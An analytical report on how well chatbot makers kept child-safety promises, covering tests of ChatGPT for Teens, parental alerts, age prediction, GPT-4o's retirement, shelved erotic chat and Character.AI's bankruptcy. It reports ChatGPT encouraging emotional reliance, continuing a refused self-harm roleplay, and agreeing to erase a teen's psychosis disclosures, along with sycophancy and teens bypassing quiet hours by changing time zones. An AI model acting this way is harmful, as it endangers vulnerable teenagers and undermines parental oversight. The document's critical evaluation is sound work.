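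The ten-point drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, and the change varied widely by topic. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. For substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

ChatGPT for Teens may not have caused the drop. About two thirds of the way through the first round of tests, OpenAI switched ChatGPT to new default models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had worse results in simulated self-harm conversations. The Institute acknowledges that a change of model could explain differences between its two rounds. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the same prompts on one model with the teen settings on and off.

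ChatGPT also fell below the Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms the Institute tests for: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect psychosis or mania. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some resource 88% of the time in both rounds. The threshold is high because a single miss can be fatal, according to the Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

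That's reasonable, but the exact number is a matter of judgment. The referral score also left out replies that told a child to talk to a parent immediately, unless they mentioned a hotline or some kind of medical help. That omission is important because telling a parent may be the most useful thing a 13-year-old can do, and ChatGPT got better at suggesting it.

The clinicians on the review panel said many of the later replies were sound, and some were better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a girl with an eating disorder hide her behaviour from her mother, recognised signs of physical danger, and told her to see a paediatrician.

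But ChatGPT asked fewer questions after the launch. The share of replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all to 13%. Before the launch, ChatGPT often used these questions to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Replies also became about half as long, which may help someone in distress, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to roughly tenth grade.

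Other failures were unrelated to the model's knowledge of mental health. During an escalating conversation about hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

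OpenAI disputes the referral findings. It told Axios that its own, larger dataset showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s over the period, as Fried reported in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (2026). Both sides could be right, because a count of displays doesn't measure how many teenagers in danger saw a hotline. The count would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school started, or if it showed hotlines to people who didn't need them. The Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for one.

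To settle the question, OpenAI would need to take the conversations in which clinicians thought a hotline was needed and publish the share in which ChatGPT displayed one, before and after the launch. It should also publish that share for the other conversations.

### Do parents get the alerts?

The Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, to find out what triggers an alert. Testers played four invented teenagers who explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating within the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

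Parents did receive alerts for two accounts in the main tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, 251 such prompts from a different account also led to two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell how recent the danger was.

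The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any single conversation is. That is possible, but four alerts are too few to show it, and one of them came on 28 August, only three days after the second round of testing began.

OpenAI's simpler explanation is that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before then (Ortutay, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). This would also explain why only the accounts in longer use produced alerts. The Institute checked and found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its findings.

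This factual dispute depends on how many accounts were in each group. Ten silent accounts that had been linked for a day would be strong evidence of a fault, while two would be weak evidence. The Institute could settle much of the dispute by publishing when it linked each account and when the first disclosure came. OpenAI could check whether its software flagged those conversations and, if so, what the reviewers decided. Better still, someone could link new accounts, wait a day and run the test again.

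Two details of the test might also explain some of the missing alerts. Half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders, and alerts about those only went live on 10 September, so any earlier test would not have triggered them. A third character lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him, so a careful reviewer might well hesitate to alert him.

Even so, the evidence supports a verdict of "failing in tests". Some of the new accounts had been linked long enough to complete the three-hour setup period, and that period can't explain an alert that came three days late. The faster alerts after the launch suggest the system may have improved, and a better test could change the verdict.

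Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, it hadn't made the delay clear to parents. It added the wait to its help page only after reviewing the Institute's findings. A parent who linked accounts out of worry about that same evening would have had no reason to think the alerts weren't working yet. An on-screen message saying when alerts become active would solve this.

The Institute also compared ChatGPT with mental health apps made for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users, so OpenAI's reviewers can't phone everyone. But OpenAI told parents that it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent. Nearly 800 prompts that called for help led to only four alerts, so the system doesn't seem to err on the side of warning parents.

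### Does ChatGPT recognise children who sign up as adults?

The Youth AI Safety Institute also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about topics like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They told ChatGPT that they were 13, and it acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to ChatGPT for Teens.

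OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks. It said users get some extra content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

A seven-day test can't show that a two-week process fails. Running the same accounts for three weeks would be more informative. The testers saw no change in the safeguards, but OpenAI could check the accounts' records to see whether the interim protections were active.

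The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI promised. In August OpenAI wrote that users who "state their age is between 13 and 17" would automatically go into the teen version. OpenAI may have meant the age given at sign-up, but a parent could reasonably think the promise covers a child who tells ChatGPT they are 13. More data can't settle what the sentence meant, but OpenAI could say whether it counts ages mentioned in conversation and how long the switch to the teen version should take.

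One message doesn't prove that a user is a child, since adults make jokes, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of their children. But someone who repeatedly says they are 13 and asks for help with middle-school homework has surely created enough doubt to warrant the "safer experience" that OpenAI promised in January. An adult placed in it by mistake can leave by taking a selfie, while a child left out of it may not know that any protection is missing.

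The Institute used too few accounts to show how well age prediction works overall. To measure that, an outside group would need to test the system on many people whose ages the group had verified. OpenAI would then have to publish how many children it classed as adults, how many adults it classed as children, and how long each decision took. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* help page says only that the system "is not perfect".

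### Does ChatGPT still act like a friend?

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the rules about friendship and roleplay by running a set of 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit romantic and sexual roleplay both times. When a tester confessed a crush on it, it said it couldn't return those feelings. It was also good at sending teenagers to a trusted adult when another person might be a danger to them.

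ChatGPT was less careful about teenagers becoming attached to it. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave the same answer before and after the launch. It also agreed to talk all night, although it mentioned the importance of sleep. When asked its favourite colour, it said "Probably deep blue" and added a heart.

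These examples aren't equally serious. A favourite colour is fairly harmless, and the Institute's criticism of phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" seems too strict, since a colder reply could discourage someone from asking for help. But the answer about worried friends encourages the kind of emotional reliance OpenAI had said its updated rules would prevent.

ChatGPT also refused roleplay inconsistently. It rejected obvious requests, such as one for a kiss, but when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were their partner. In another test, it said it wouldn't play out a scene in which someone threatened to harm themselves, then continued the scene in the next sentence. Continuing the scene clearly broke OpenAI's rules, which forbid first-person violent roleplay with teenagers even when it isn't graphic.

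### Time limits and study settings

Parents can set Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could leave this mode by deleting "@study" from the start of a message. They could also press a button marked "Show me the answer".

OpenAI says the exit from Study Hours is deliberate and that it chose a flexible design after consulting teenagers and education experts. Its August announcement said only that Study Mode would be on "by default" at those times, so the exit doesn't break a promise. The disagreement is about what parents would expect the setting to do. A survey of parents who use it could show whether they think it stops teenagers from leaving Study Mode.

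Quiet Hours are supposed to lock teenagers out, and they did unless a teenager changed the time zone on their device. OpenAI could fix this by using its own clock instead of the device's.

Break reminders worked less well. OpenAI said in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that teenagers who spend extended time in ChatGPT would get more reminders. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw only two, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The system seems to measure the length of a chat rather than total time in the app, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats could go all evening without a reminder.

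### Can parents trust the tester?

The Institute takes money from companies whose products it tests. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Common Sense Media also worked with OpenAI in January 2026 on a California ballot measure on child safety (Common Sense Media, 2026).

The group might go easy on ChatGPT because of OpenAI's money and the joint campaign, or be harsh on it because of money from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Neither seems a good reason to dismiss the results. The Institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product. It let OpenAI check the draft for factual errors, and printed the company's objection about account linking.

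The Institute didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed with each other. This omission matters more for judgments such as whether a reply sounds too much like a friend than for whether it names a hotline. The Institute also didn't test voice mode, which many teenagers may use, and it ran all its tests from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Meta and Google

Meta made its main promises to parents after Reuters revealed in August 2025 that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages.

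That October, Mosseri and Wang promised that parents would soon be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors. Removing access protects more children than a setting that each parent has to find, as long as the company knows which users are children.

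Meta's general assistant, a separate product, was one of four chatbots that Common Sense Media (2025) tested with a Stanford laboratory, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All four had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the test took place before the company introduced important updates for teenagers. It also said its AIs were trained to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm and to direct teenagers to expert help.

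A newer test on teen accounts would show whether those updates worked. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did poorly in the Oxford study of longer conversations, but it was tested without the protections that Meta adds to its own apps.

Meta has until the end of December 2026 to make its promised self-harm alerts for parents available worldwide, so it is too early to judge whether it has kept that promise. The dispute over ChatGPT's alerts suggests that when Meta releases its own, it should publish how long linking accounts takes, what triggers an alert, and how soon parents should expect one.

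Google promised in April 2026 to protect minors from emotional dependence on Gemini. By May, Common Sense Media had rated Google's Gemini product for schools and ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The Gemini rating covers only the school product, so it doesn't show whether Google's new protections work in the consumer app.

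Google's promise is also hard to check, because dependence develops over weeks or months. Researchers would need to follow teenagers over time and compare their use of Gemini with changes in their sleep, friendships and schoolwork. Only Google has the full usage records, so the verdict for now is "cannot be determined from outside". Outsiders could still test part of the promise by giving Gemini the Institute's 168 prompts to see whether it encourages a teenager to keep talking when their friends are worried.

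## When have companies withdrawn a product or plan, and what made them do it?

Paying users made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o within days of removing it. OpenAI also shelved its plan for erotic chat after advisers, staff and investors objected. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. It went bankrupt a year later, mainly because it spent far more than it earned. No court or regulator ordered any of these changes, so the companies remained free to undo them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

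### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested at once, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The next day Sam Altman said subscribers could keep using the old model, and within a week it was back for all paying users. He called the sudden removal a mistake and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again.

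OpenAI had good reasons to move people off GPT-4o. Three days before launching GPT-5, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5 also did much better in the company's sycophancy tests. OpenAI still gave GPT-4o back to paying customers a week after that admission.

The users had serious objections, though. Some had built writing projects or work routines around GPT-4o and lost them overnight. Others said its warmth had helped them through illness or loneliness, and that GPT-5 felt like a stranger. They were adults who had paid for a product, and most had probably come to no harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test also suggested that GPT-5 wasn't safer on every measure.

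Removing a model overnight can also hurt the people a company most wants to protect. Someone who relies on a chatbot emotionally may grieve its loss and have few people to turn to. That is a reason to give users notice and help with the change, but it doesn't require keeping the model forever. The people who still chose GPT-4o months after newer models came out were probably among those most attached to it, so keeping it available was risky too.

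On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is "plenty of notice" for a user who only needs to export some files, but it is short for someone who has talked to the model every day for a year.

OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because most people use ChatGPT for free and free users couldn't select the model. Even so, 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people. OpenAI also said it had used feedback from GPT-4o's fans to improve the personality of its newer models.

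OpenAI didn't present retiring GPT-4o as a safety measure, although by then it faced about a dozen lawsuits, many of them over that model. Legal risk may well have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. OpenAI also retired the model only from ChatGPT, so developers could still use it through the API for the time being, without the protections OpenAI adds to its own app.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update within days, responding to its most vocal users, who wanted less flattery. In August it again responded to its most vocal users, who this time wanted their old chatbot back. User pressure gets quick results, but it doesn't reliably make chatbots safer.

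### Adult mode and the council that opposed it

On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". He also said it would allow erotica for verified adults in December.

Altman gave no evidence in his post that OpenAI had mitigated the problems, and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly asked for some. OpenAI published its figures on unsafe replies 13 days after the post.

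On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI also introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology. The council meets regularly with the company to advise on what healthy interaction with AI looks like for people of all ages, but it has no veto. OpenAI had written in September that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

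That is a fair division of responsibility, since the advisers don't run the company and families can't sensibly sue them for its decisions. But it leaves open what happens when OpenAI disagrees with its experts, and adult mode was an early test of that.

In January 2026, OpenAI's advisory council objected to the company's plan for an erotic version of ChatGPT. Advisers warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy emotional attachments with serious effects on mental health, and one said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

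OpenAI kept its plan for adult mode for more than two months after the council objected. It had already missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again, reportedly to work on higher priorities (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely.

By then OpenAI had several other reasons to stop:

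- Engineers found it hard to make models that had learned to avoid sexual content produce it reliably. When they trained on sexual material, the models also generated illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
- The company's age-prediction system still misclassified about one user in ten, so some children would probably have got through.
- Some employees doubted that erotic chat fitted OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity.
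- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive. That's plausible, but it's unclear from the reporting how much was due to them and how much to the technical problems, which might have delayed the launch anyway. The council's advice was probably one of several causes, but OpenAI didn't treat it as binding, or it would have stopped in January.

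An advisory council can influence a company even without a veto. Once the press had reported the warning, launching became riskier for OpenAI, because anyone harmed later could point out that its own experts had predicted the harm. But this influence depends on the advice becoming public, since a company can ignore a private warning without that added risk. Publishing the council's advice on major launches, with OpenAI's reply, would give the members more influence without making them responsible for the product.

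OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would do long-term research on the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the feature. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's confidence in October. Even if he was right that OpenAI had reduced the risks of suicide and psychosis, that progress was a weak reason to expect erotic chats to be safe if the company knew little about their effects.

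OpenAI abandoned its promise of erotica for adults and may have done so because it listened to concerns. Its users are probably better off as a result.

### How Character.AI shut out teenagers

Character.AI at first responded to lawsuits by adding safeguards, while still letting teenagers talk to its invented characters for hours. When Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, the company announced a pop-up directing users at risk to a suicide hotline, a clearer reminder that the characters aren't real people, and a notice after an hour of use. After more families sued that December, it introduced a stricter model for teenagers, and in March 2025 it offered parents weekly reports on their children's use.

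On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, the company went much further and said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" that were in many ways "more conservative than our peers". The company also planned a separate experience for under-18s.

In its announcement, the company acknowledged questions from regulators and critical news reports. By then it faced several lawsuits and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots' effects on children. Fortune (2026) noted that the changes might also protect the company from further legal action. Concern for teenagers and fear of liability probably both led to the restriction, but outsiders can't measure how much each contributed.

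Character.AI met its deadline, but state attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that the restriction applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. They also warned that because Character.AI had adopted the restriction voluntarily, the company or a future buyer could drop it at any time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a report on their filing.

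### The settlements

In January 2026, news broke that Character.AI was settling with several families, including those who had brought the *Garcia* and *Montoya* cases. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) says the other defendants were likely to settle too, namely the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the *Garcia* case in October 2026, after the settlement.

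A settlement can be good for a family because it spares them a trial that might last years, and the money is more certain than a verdict the company could appeal. But the public learned little from these settlements, because the company didn't have to explain in open court what its staff had known about the risks. The settlements also left the design questions to later cases and regulators.

Kentucky's attorney general acted almost immediately, suing Character.AI and both its founders on 8 January. As of mid-October, this was still the only such state lawsuit against the company. Other states had been negotiating safety terms with the company but told the court that they "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy.

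### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale or reorganisation of its business. Chief executive Colin Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

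Character.AI's finances suggest that the lawsuits did not destroy the company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from Adams's court declaration. In 2025, Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. It cut computing costs to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

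Character.AI told the court that its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). Shutting out teenagers may have reduced its income, but under-18s made up only about a tenth of its US accounts by declared age, and probably a smaller share of paying subscribers. Without the lawsuits, the company might have lasted longer or found new investors, but it would still have needed to close a very large gap between its income and its costs.

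### Who answers for a bankrupt company's promises?

Character.AI is selling its business in two parts. Disney, which demanded in 2025 that the company stop using its characters, would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would take over the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). As of 5 December, the judge had not approved either deal, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

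*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), published by the company, includes the court's sale notice, under which buyers would get the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. In general, that means a buyer gets the app without the old company's debts. Anyone the chatbot harmed before the sale would have to seek compensation from whatever money the old company has left, alongside its other creditors.

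Character.AI's bankruptcy sales may not raise enough to cover its debts. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts those debts at more than $50 million. The cash part of the app sale is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million would bring the total to $44.7 million before bankruptcy costs, which creditors usually bear. The buyers may take on some of the debts, which could reduce the shortfall.

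Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the company will treat the lawsuits against it. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private suits against the bankrupt company, but it doesn't automatically protect other defendants. Families with open claims could therefore still pursue the founders or Google if they can show those defendants were responsible. States can usually continue to enforce consumer law against a bankrupt company, though collecting a penalty from it is harder.

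The company's safety promises have less legal protection than its debts. A creditor can at least file a claim for an unpaid bill, but a parent who relied on the company's decision to end open-ended chat has no such claim on the new owner unless a law, the sale contract or the judge's order requires the restriction to continue.

In their October notice, the states called for any buyer to check ages by more than a stated birthday, restrict minors' open-ended chats, provide crisis safeguards and remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors. But the company's standard sale contract omitted all nine conditions the states had set, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In November the states argued that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that state consumer protection and chatbot laws require,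 as Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

Until late November, outsiders couldn't tell who would be answerable for the app. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the company asked the court to keep its financial backer secret. Character.AI then revealed that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

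The states had more visible success on privacy. The original plan covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Some of those users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that presented themselves as therapists. After 42 attorneys general objected, the company announced that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to Smirks and Pangs, but it didn't say whether it would delete them.

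Like the chat restriction, this protection misses children wrongly recorded as adults. The states believe Character.AI made this mistake with many children between 2022 and 2025, and those children's conversations could still be sold. In November, an official appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the judge independently. Bankruptcy law provides for this role in some sales but has no equivalent for a chatbot's crisis features.

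The auction announcement says Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the app. This new promise doesn't specify any feature, date or measure. The announcement also doesn't mention the independent AI Safety Lab that Character.AI had promised to fund.

The verdicts below apply as of 5 December 2026.

| Promise | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "plenty of notice" before withdrawing GPT-4o again | Aug 2025 | None, as "plenty" has no fixed meaning |
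| OpenAI: erotica for verified adults in December | 14 Oct 2025 | Abandoned |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | 29 Oct 2025 | Kept for users it identifies as minors; cannot be determined from outside for the rest |
| Smirks and Pangs: maintain the app's safety standards | 2 Dec 2026 | None, as the sale has not closed |

### Is withdrawing a product a form of accountability?

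After Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers with four weeks' notice, it became harder for the makers of other companion apps to argue that such a step was impractical. Withdrawing a product also protects users immediately, while a lawsuit may take years.

Accountability usually means that a company withdraws the product or plan, explains what went wrong and bears some of the consequences. OpenAI came close after the April 2025 rollback, when it published a long account of its mistakes. It published nothing comparable about GPT-4o's retirement, which it attributed to low use.

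US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making fixes. The same rule makes sense in public debate about withdrawals. If critics treat each new restriction as proof of guilt, companies will have a reason to delay the next one.

Withdrawing a product can make it harder to establish how it behaved. Because OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, independent researchers can't test the product as Adam Raine or Allan Brooks used it, with the same system prompt, memory and safeguards. They have to rely on saved transcripts and whatever versions and records OpenAI has kept.

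The judge in the Character.AI hearing could write the restriction on teenagers' chats into the sale order. Unlike a voluntary withdrawal, that would stop the new owner from dropping the restriction just because teenagers are good for business.

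## What do the companies' own figures prove?

On 27 October 2025, soon after Sam Altman claimed to have mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT, OpenAI published what still appear to be the fullest figures from any chatbot maker on users in distress. The figures are good evidence that an update to GPT-5 made ChatGPT's replies safer, but they don't show how often the replies still failed or whether fewer people came to harm.

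### How many users show signs of a crisis?

OpenAI estimated the share of people using ChatGPT in a given week who show each of three signs. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
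| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide uses a wider definition than the user figure, because it also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Adding up the three rows would count some people twice, since one person may appear in more than one row.

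These numbers are estimates based on what people typed, and nobody examined the users. They were mostly reported as counts of people, as in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. If its software wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users as suicidal, those errors would add 400,000 people to the count, a third of the 1.2 million.

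A weekly figure also isn't enough to calculate a yearly total. The same 1.2 million people might return every week, or most might be new each week, which would make the yearly total many times higher.

### Three measurements of one update

OpenAI's main claim was that the 3 October update had cut replies that fell short of desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. That range comes from conversations with real users. OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies, and ran automated tests on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The table shows the reduction in poor replies as measured by each method.

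| Area | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

All nine results show an improvement, so the update very likely helped. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on how it is measured. For psychosis and mania, the automated figure is more than twice the clinicians' figure.

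One reason is that the methods use different starting points. The figures from live traffic and automated tests compare the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. This should have made the clinicians' figures larger, because OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A 25% cut followed by a 65% cut would total about 74%, but the clinicians found a cut of 39%.

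Disagreement among the clinicians could explain much of that gap. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If an update cut poor replies from 40% to 10%, but each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. Their ratings would show a fall from 43% to 22%, which is a cut of 49% instead of the true 75%. Real disagreements aren't all random mistakes, since experts can have different ideas of a good reply, but the clinicians' ratings may well have understated the improvement.

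The automated tests probably overstate how much newer models have improved. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Suppose two equally good models each fail one conversation in ten, independently of each other. On a test containing only the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second about 90%.

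OpenAI's tests were less lopsided than that, but the two biggest gains came from the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance, which OpenAI created after releasing the August model. The addendum also gives results for two self-harm tests of an older type, on which poor replies fell by only 47% and 44%. The update may have focused on psychosis and reliance, or the choice of test conversations may have exaggerated its gains there.

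The two documents, published on the same day, also describe the scores differently. In its post, OpenAI says that 92% of replies about psychosis and mania complied with its "desired behaviors". In the addendum, what seems to be the same score, 0.926, is the share of replies that contained nothing its policies forbid. Those standards are quite different, since a bland reply that ignores someone's delusion might break no rule and still be far from what a clinician would want.

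Reporters have also misread the results from the hard test cases. According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% is actually the share of replies that fell short in any way in conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI didn't say how often ChatGPT fails to offer helplines in ordinary use, and the rate could be higher or lower.

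### What OpenAI left out

The most useful missing number is the rate of poor replies in live traffic before the update. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which is 500,000 in every billion. A 65% cut in poor replies to those messages would leave 17,500 per billion messages if the starting rate was 10%, but only 1,750 if it was 1%. OpenAI must have known the starting rate to calculate the cut, so it could have published that rate.

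The live figures also cover only conversations that OpenAI's software recognised as sensitive. If someone hinted at suicide and the software missed it, a bad reply would probably not count as a failure.

OpenAI also didn't say what happened to users afterwards. Someone can receive a compliant reply and never call the helpline. Measuring this would be hard because OpenAI can't see what users do outside the chat, and asking them about a crisis raises privacy problems. But it could have surveyed volunteers or reported how many people clicked on a helpline link.

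OpenAI trained the model with detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it calls taxonomies, and used the same guides to grade it. It published two sample replies but not the guides or the test conversations, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests. It also didn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. Knowing this could have influenced their ratings.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Allan Brooks's conversations, responded the next day in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Adler had led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, when the company banned erotic uses of its models. He argued that OpenAI should now prove it could handle the risks instead of asking for trust. He called the new statistics a small step and criticised the company for omitting historical comparisons that would show whether things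 had improved.

That criticism is only half right, because OpenAI did compare its replies before and after the update. However, it gave no earlier estimate of how many users were in distress, so nobody can tell whether the 0.07% and the two 0.15% figures were rising or falling. Even a trend would be hard to interpret, because the share could rise if more people with mental illness started using ChatGPT. But a sudden jump after a new model came out would be a valuable warning, and detecting it would take more than one set of figures.

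Adler wanted OpenAI to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other kinds of safety data. He conceded that such reports are imperfect. Their main advantage is that a company committed to a schedule can't easily wait for good news before publishing. Some of the testing is also cheap. Adler put the cost of checking a model for sycophancy at less than $10 of computing power.

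OpenAI warned in October that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" because its methods would keep changing. Better tests are worth having, but if OpenAI changes its tests each time without also running the old ones, even regular reports won't show a trend.

### What happened to the numbers afterwards

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated its estimates of how many users are in distress. Its February 2026 post described new test methods and "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, but gave no new percentages. By October 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users. If the old shares still held, about 1.8 million people a week would be showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 would be showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the old shares may no longer hold, because they are a year old and ChatGPT's main model has changed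 often. OpenAI had also said from the start that the estimates might change materially.

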